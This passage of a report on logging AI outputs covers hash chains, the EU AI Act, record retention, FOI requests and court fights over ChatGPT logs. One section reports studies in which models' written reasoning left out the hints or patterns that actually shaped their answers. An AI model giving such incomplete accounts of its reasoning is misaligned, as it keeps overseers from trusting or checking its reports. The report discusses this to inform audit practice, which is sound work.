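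Storing so little helps protect privacy. The heating entry reveals that a named woman was in hospital, and a log of 500 such letters a day would soon become a sensitive database. Ojewale and colleagues therefore advise organisations to prefer metadata to raw text. For consequential outputs, discarding the text altogether would go too far. The office can keep the full text in a separate store that few people can open and put only its hash in the shared log. Anyone who later presents the letter can then check it against the hash.

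### How a hash chain exposes changes

An administrator with enough access may still be able to edit an append-only log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. In a chain, each record's hash also depends on the one before it:

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub> || r<sub>i</sub>)

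Here r<sub>i</sub> is the record, h<sub>i−1</sub> is the previous hash, || means joining the two end to end, and H is the hash function. The Python program uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 64 characters.

In a toy version small enough to check with a calculator, each record is a number and the hash is the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from an agreed value of 10.

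| Record | Content | Previous hash joined to record | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application 412 | 10412 | 33 |
| 2 | Draft open for 019 seconds | 33019 | 39 |
| 3 | Letter released at 1004 | 391004 | 94 |

Suppose the reviewer's manager changes 019 seconds to 240 to make the review look more careful. Joining 33 and 240 gives 33240, whose hash is 66. The stored hash is 39, so the alteration is obvious. If the manager replaces 39 with 66, the third record no longer fits, because the hash of 661004 is 46, not 94. To hide the change, the manager has to recalculate every later hash as well.

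In the toy version, about one change in 97 would go unnoticed by chance. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash.

### What the chain cannot show

If the manager recalculates every hash, the chain is consistent again but ends in 46 instead of 94. Only someone who kept a copy of the old hash can tell that the chain has changed. The office therefore has to send the latest hash to someone outside its control, a step called anchoring. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring the logs of AI agents on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A benefits office could achieve much the same by emailing the latest hash to its external auditor every day, provided the auditor keeps the emails.

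Anchoring protects a record only once a hash covering it has been sent. If the office sends its hash at six each evening, someone could rewrite the 10:04 record at noon without leaving a trace.

Cutting records off the end is even easier. If someone deletes the third record, the first two still have valid hashes. Replaying the chain therefore reveals truncation only if the auditor already knows the final hash or the number of records, although Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying it confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log.

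A hash chain also can't establish that an entry was true when someone wrote it. The chain will preserve a false statement if the reviewer types "checked against the rules" without opening them, or the wrong name if the reviewer logs in with a colleague's password.

A log cannot by itself show that an output went unrecorded. A caseworker who drafts a letter in a private chatbot account, for example, leaves no record in the office's system. The office can catch some of these cases by comparing the log with an independent count. If the post room sent 500 letters and the log has entries for 497, the office needs to find out why three are missing.

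### Why not run the prompt again?

An office that has no record of an output often can't recreate it by entering the same prompt, because the software may produce different words the next time.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely word, does not guarantee the same answer to the same question. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one question to the same model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. Computers round off as they add, so a sum can depend slightly on the order of its parts, and that order changed with how many other requests the server was handling. A small difference can change one word, and then everything after it may change. When He rewrote the calculations to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. An organisation that runs its own model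 could do the same, but one that rents a model usually cannot.

The system may also have changed in the meantime. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that providers update safety filters and system instructions as well as the model itself, and that deployers change the document collections and prompts. The provider may have withdrawn the old version.

Failing to reproduce an error is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't make it. If the model invents a paragraph in 2% of its letters, an investigator who runs the prompt 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing an invented paragraph. Reruns are more useful for estimating how often the tool fails. The office could run the heating prompt 1,000 times with version 11 of the instructions and 1,000 times with version 12 to find out whether the change made invented paragraphs more common.

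### Can the model explain what it did?

The model has no log of its earlier calculations. If an investigator asked it why it cited paragraph 7(3), it would probably produce a fluent answer, but that answer would be new text generated after the event.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is better evidence than a later explanation because it comes from the time of the decision, but it can still leave out what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

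Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on two models trained to reason at length, adding hints about the answer to the questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. Newer models may do better or worse, but an investigator who reads one explanation cannot tell whether it is complete.

The office should still save any reasoning text that the tool provides, because it can help an investigator decide where to look. If the reasoning includes a remark that no paragraph bans late applications, the investigator has a strong lead, but still needs to check it against the retrieved passages and, where possible, reruns. Some providers show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence.

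### A click is not a review

The approval field proves only that someone using reviewer 204's account pressed a button at 10:04, not that they read the letter.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and weak oversight. It proposes also recording when authority passes between person and system, the system's intended and actual roles, when someone exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. The paper applies this proposal to an invented hiring process and to Moffatt v. Air Canada, so it has not shown that the extra fields would work in a real office.

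An investigator can learn more from review times and opened documents than from a click, but one 19-second review is ambiguous because an experienced reviewer may know the scheme rules by heart. A pattern is much more convincing. If reviewer 204 approved 400 letters in a week, spent about 15 seconds on each and never opened the rules, it is hard to believe that they checked the citations properly. In the clinical example from Ojewale and colleagues, the hospital likewise needs to know how often doctors accepted the tool's drafts with hardly any edits.

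Reviewers can defeat these measures by leaving a document open while they do something else. Close monitoring also burdens staff, and Ojewale and colleagues warn against using audit logs as an excuse for surveillance.

It would be better if the check itself produced the evidence. The software could ask the reviewer to highlight the sentence in the rules that supports each citation, and save the highlighted text. There is no sentence to highlight for paragraph 7(3), so an honest reviewer would discover the problem at once. A careless reviewer might highlight paragraph 7(1) instead, but the investigator could then see what they had relied on.

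### What Article 12 requires

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. The rule starts to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems in December 2027.

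Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, including those that assess benefit claims, the article does not expressly require logs to include the prompt, the retrieved passages, the output or the reviewer's edits. A provider could argue that some of these are not relevant events.

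The Interaction-Trace paper reads the article more strictly and considers ordinary system logs insufficient for high-risk work involving people. That aim is sensible but has little support in the article's wording, which mentions reviewers only for biometric systems. A court or regulator would have to read the stricter requirement into the general purposes.

### Two unfinished standards

Technical standards are meant to fill in the detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a company follows a European standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirements. The EU has not listed a logging standard. It listed the quality management standard in October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

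*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how two forthcoming logging standards fit together. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers the technical side of logging, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to the AI Act. In June 2026, the international standard was a final draft and the European one had just gone out for comment.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is due for publication on 30 May 2027. It could move faster than usual because CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards bodies, decided that AI standards may skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. If the draft skips the vote, comments from that stage would have to wait for the next edition, so the first edition could be published with known weaknesses.

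That draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The heating tool could pass that test on 3 November, since it was the right version and was writing decision letters, as its maker intended. But the draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a log could record that nobody opened the rules.

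The 2025 version of the international draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, is more detailed. It describes a log entry as having parts such as a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity rating. It lists three kinds of trigger for an entry: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight, such as a user overriding the system.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists what that version would require logs to contain. Most of the list concerns software errors, such as error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. An invented paragraph produces none of these, so the software would log the heating letter as a successful request that finished on time.

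The final texts may differ, but a supplier that advertises compliance with either standard may not keep the records needed to investigate a false letter. When a benefits office buys the tool, it can write the required fields into the contract and, before signing, ask the supplier to produce one complete entry for a test letter.

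## Who can demand the records, and how long should they be kept?

A complete record can protect an organisation or be used against it. If the reviewer of the heating letter had opened the scheme rules and questioned paragraph 7(3), the record would be the city's best defence. Instead, the record shows a 19-second review, which would help the applicant's lawyer, and a leak would expose the applicant's stay in hospital. A city that keeps no records avoids both problems, but it cannot prove that it acted properly in the cases where it did.

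### Minimum periods

| Rule | Who must keep what | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 19 (EU) | Providers of high-risk systems: automatic logs under their control | A period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26 (EU) | Deployers of high-risk systems: automatic logs under their control | The same |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US) | Securities brokers: communications about their business, including internal ones | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
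| FINRA Rule 4511 (US) | FINRA members: records that its rules require without setting another period | Six years |
| HIPAA (US) | Healthcare providers and health insurers: privacy and security policies, and actions they must document | Six years from creation or, if later, from when a policy was last in effect |
| Freedom of Information Act (UK) | Public authorities: no general duty to keep a particular record | None |

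The AI Act's retention periods apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. The texts of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* both allow other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, to change the six-month period for keeping logs. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* explains that financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. If a supplier holds the logs, a benefits office may have no logs under its control to keep, so its contract should entitle it to a copy.

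Keeping records for six months is often not enough. Journalists found the false citations in Deloitte's Canadian report six months after the province released it. In England and Wales, a client normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. An organisation that deletes its logs as soon as it is allowed to may have no records left when a claim arrives.

HIPAA requires hospitals to keep certain documents for six years, such as the risk assessment they make after a data leak. It sets no retention period for medical records, which state law usually governs, and it does not clearly cover raw system logs.

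### Is a prompt a record?

In January 2025 the magazine New Scientist asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of its minister, Peter Kyle. The magazine said in its request, included in DSIT's *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025), that the history was government data even if Kyle owned the account. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that DSIT refused because the history included personal conversations. The magazine then asked only for conversations Kyle had held in an official capacity, and DSIT released them on 11 March.

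Kyle had asked ChatGPT which podcasts he should appear on, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, and what antimatter and digital inclusion were (DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). Earlier attempts to obtain ministers' search histories had failed on the grounds that a search produces no new information (The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?*). A chatbot does produce new information, because it writes an answer.

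The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's information rights regulator, has since stated in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* that prompts and outputs from staff's work at a public authority are subject to the Freedom of Information Act if the authority holds them in recorded form. If a tool keeps past conversations, the authority must search it when a request covers them. Inaccurate information is not exempt, so an authority might have to release a draft that cites an invented rule, along with an explanation of its doubts about the draft's accuracy. The ICO also tells authorities to move official content into their own records system and set a retention period there.

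The Act does not require an authority to save every prompt, but destroying a record to defeat an existing request is a crime. Some answers also depend on what staff report, and a requester has no practical way to check private accounts. In *Special Advisers and ChatGPT documentation*, the Scottish Government said it held no transcripts because its special advisers had confirmed that they did not use AI for government business.

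The question is less settled in American finance and healthcare. A letter that a broker sends to a customer is a communication under Rule 17a-4, whether a person or a model drafted it. A prompt is harder to classify because only software receives it. FINRA's December 2025 oversight report suggests storing prompt and output logs as a practice for firms to consider, but it doesn't create a new duty to keep every prompt. A cautious broker will keep prompts and outputs anyway, since regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion for failing to preserve business messages on private phones.

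Under HIPAA, patients can see the records that a provider uses to make decisions about them. These probably include an AI summary that a doctor relied on to choose a treatment, but not a draft letter that the doctor deleted unread.

### Regulators and the people concerned

Regulators can usually demand records without suing anyone. American securities regulators can inspect the records a broker must keep during a routine examination. Under the AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must cooperate with the authorities (Taylor Wessing, *Obligations on deployers*).

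Freedom of information laws mostly apply to public bodies, but the GDPR lets people ask any public or private organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Slaughter and May's *AI-generated DSARs* compares the two rights. If the GDPR applied to the heating scheme, the applicant could ask for the prompt and the draft because both concern her. She might not receive the system instructions or the reviewer's name.

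People also use AI to write such requests, and some of the requests cite rulings that do not exist. The ICO says a freedom of information request with a false citation can still be valid, so an authority cannot reject it for that reason alone.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

An opponent in a lawsuit can obtain many more records than a member of the public can. American courts let each side demand relevant documents from the other, within proportionate limits, in a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations joined it. They wanted users' conversations as evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles.

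OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of a user's request. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make it preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, Wang ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025).

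According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most software connected to OpenAI's models. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, or businesses whose agreements meant that OpenAI stored nothing. If a law firm with a Team account deleted a client's details, OpenAI could therefore still have them stored, and a small legal and security team could access them.

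The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to save new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI had to retain the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had identified.

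The two sides also disputed how many logs OpenAI should hand over. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The plaintiffs asked the court for 120 million in July 2025, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026.

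Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) sets out the reasons. Three safeguards together met the privacy concerns: the sample was tiny compared with OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the lawyers could use the material. Conversations that copied nothing were also relevant because they might support OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein also found no rule requiring the court to choose the least burdensome method.

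Stein's ruling does not mean that every judge would order the same, because he reviewed Wang's decisions under a deferential test. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes him as writing that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law". He might also have upheld a decision in favor of OpenAI's narrower search.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before it installed a filter to block the reproduction of protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they also accuse it of deleting conversation logs.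 These remain allegations. Under the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge can remedy the harm to the other side, but can presume that the lost material was unfavourable to the party that lost it only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of it.

The users had no part in the lawsuit, and their employers may not have known that the conversations existed. An organisation that relies on a provider's promise to delete data should read the exceptions for legal duties, and pay for zero retention if its data is sensitive enough. With zero retention, it has to keep its own copy of anything it may need as evidence.

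### Privilege and confidentiality

A lawyer or doctor with a duty of confidentiality must not volunteer a client's or patient's information, but a court can often order them to disclose it. Privilege is narrower, but it gives stronger protection because it lets someone withhold relevant evidence even from a court.

American law has two main protections against having to disclose legal work. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and the client can lose the privilege by sharing those communications with almost any outsider. The work product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. This protection usually survives sharing unless the material reaches the opponent or is likely to.

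Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after learning he was the target of an investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. His lawyers claimed that attorney-client privilege and the work-product doctrine protected the documents, but Judge Jed Rakoff rejected both claims in *United States v. Heppner* (2026).

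Rakoff found that attorney-client privilege did not apply, first because Claude is not a lawyer. The conversations were also not confidential, since Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. Because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction, the question was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude, which disclaims giving any. Sending the conversations to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because he had prepared them on his own initiative and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

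Rakoff added that privilege might have applied if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because the tool might then have resembled an expert whom a lawyer brings in to help.

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling in court, federal magistrate judge Anthony Patti protected a litigant's AI conversations in Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan case. Sohyon Warner was representing herself in an employment suit and had used ChatGPT to prepare. Patti held that she had not given up protection by using ChatGPT, because doing so neither disclosed the material to her opponent nor made such disclosure likely (Proskauer, *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product*). He called generative AI programs "tools, not persons" and warned that the opposite rule would strip protection from nearly all modern drafting, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different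 Outcomes*.

A Texas business court reached a similar result in the Tate case on 3 June 2026. The next day, according to the law firm Jones Walker, a New York state judge in Assini v. Hayward blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, ruling that using an AI tool does not surrender confidentiality or waive work product protection.

ACEDS's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* argues that the outcome depends on who used the AI tool and why. Warner was a self-represented party, while Heppner had lawyers but acted without them. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* likewise treats the two rulings as applying the same principles to different facts.

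That reconciles the rulings' outcomes better than it reconciles their reasoning. Rakoff thought the privacy policy destroyed any reasonable expectation of confidentiality, but the New York state judge held that using the tool did not give it up. Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant's AI Conversations* attributes the Texas result partly to a state rule that protects material prepared "by or for a party". However, the federal rule for civil cases has almost the same words, so a federal judge could reject Rakoff's requirement that a lawyer direct the work without relying on Texas law. All these rulings come from trial courts and do not bind other judges.

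Most AI drafting in regulated work has neither protection, because staff do it as routine business and not to get legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. The city could not make the heating record privileged by emailing it to its lawyers after a complaint. A report that those lawyers commission for an expected lawsuit is much more likely to be protected. Using a business account with strict confidentiality terms would address Rakoff's point about the privacy policy, but not his point that Claude isn't a lawyer.

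### Erasure and the case for a deletion date

The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. People can ask for erasure sooner, but an organisation can turn down the request if EU or national law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The city could therefore keep the heating record while the applicant can still challenge the refusal, but not indefinitely just in case it becomes useful.

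An American court order does not automatically count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so OpenAI risked breaching the GDPR if it followed Wang's original order for European users' logs. The later agreement to exclude those logs reduced that risk.

At 500 letters a day over 250 working days, a benefits office creates 125,000 entries a year. If it kept the full text for six years, it would hold 750,000 entries, many of them about illness or debt. If nearly all appeals and complaints arrive within 18 months, the office could delete the text after that and keep only the model versions, times, approvals and hashes for the rest of the six years. It would then hold 187,500 full entries at a time. In year four, it could still establish who approved a letter and check a copy against its hash, but it could not recover the text the model had been given.

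| Measure | What it protects against | What it loses as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Separate store for full text | Wide access through the ordinary log | If the text is gone, the hash only confirms a copy that someone else kept |
| Redaction | Exposure of names and other details | Context, and sometimes the error itself |
| Encryption | Theft of the stored files | Nothing while someone has the key, and everything if nobody does |
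| Restricted access | Curious or careless colleagues | No content, but outsiders must trust the few who control it |
| Fixed deletion date | A growing store of old personal data | Any error that surfaces later |
| Litigation hold | Deletion of evidence once a dispute is likely | Whatever the organisation had already deleted |

Redaction does the most damage when an organisation redacts its only copy of a record. The reviewer's only edit in the heating record was to correct a surname. If software blanked out every surname, an investigator could not see what the reviewer had spent 19 seconds on. The plaintiffs in the OpenAI case similarly allege that redactions hid the names of news outlets and reporters and made the logs harder to search, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*. An organisation should keep the original in the restricted store and redact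 only the copies it gives out.

A court can order the organisation to decrypt its records. A separate encrypted store with few users is the best compromise, and the organisation can set software to delete the records on a fixed date. But staff must be able to suspend deletion quickly. If the applicant's lawyer writes to the city in month 17, staff have until month 18 to stop the deletion of her record and of other letters from the same template. Deletion should resume when the dispute ends.

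### Does logging amount to surveillance?

A full log of prompts reveals far more about an employee than the finished letter does. It includes questions they were embarrassed to ask, drafts they abandoned and how long the work took. Staff who expect a manager or a journalist to read the log may switch from the approved tool to a private phone. They may also stop asking basic questions. Kyle asked what antimatter is, and a minister who fears ridicule may choose not to ask.

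Nobody has measured how large this effect is in regulated work. Still, the record belongs to a decision about someone else. A caseworker who refuses a grant already has to leave a file, and the applicant's interest in seeing how the refusal was reached is stronger than the caseworker's interest in hiding it. A log can also protect staff. If a reviewer had complained that the citation checker was turned off, the log would show that the manager who signed the waiver was responsible.

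That reply is convincing only for consequential outputs. An employer does not need to keep a question about antimatter for six years. It could save full records only when staff use the tool for a decision, a filing or a letter, and delete other conversations after 30 days unless a record-keeping law or a legal hold covers them. Any conversations that still exist could be subject to a request.

Employers also need limits on their own use of the log. In Bărbulescu v. Romania (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages. The Romanian courts had failed to establish, among other things, whether the employer had warned him in advance about the monitoring. An employer can tell staff what it records, require a reason each time someone opens a full entry, and log who opened it. It should also bar managers from using the log to rank employees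 by speed, because that would reward the reviewer who approved the heating letter in 19 seconds.
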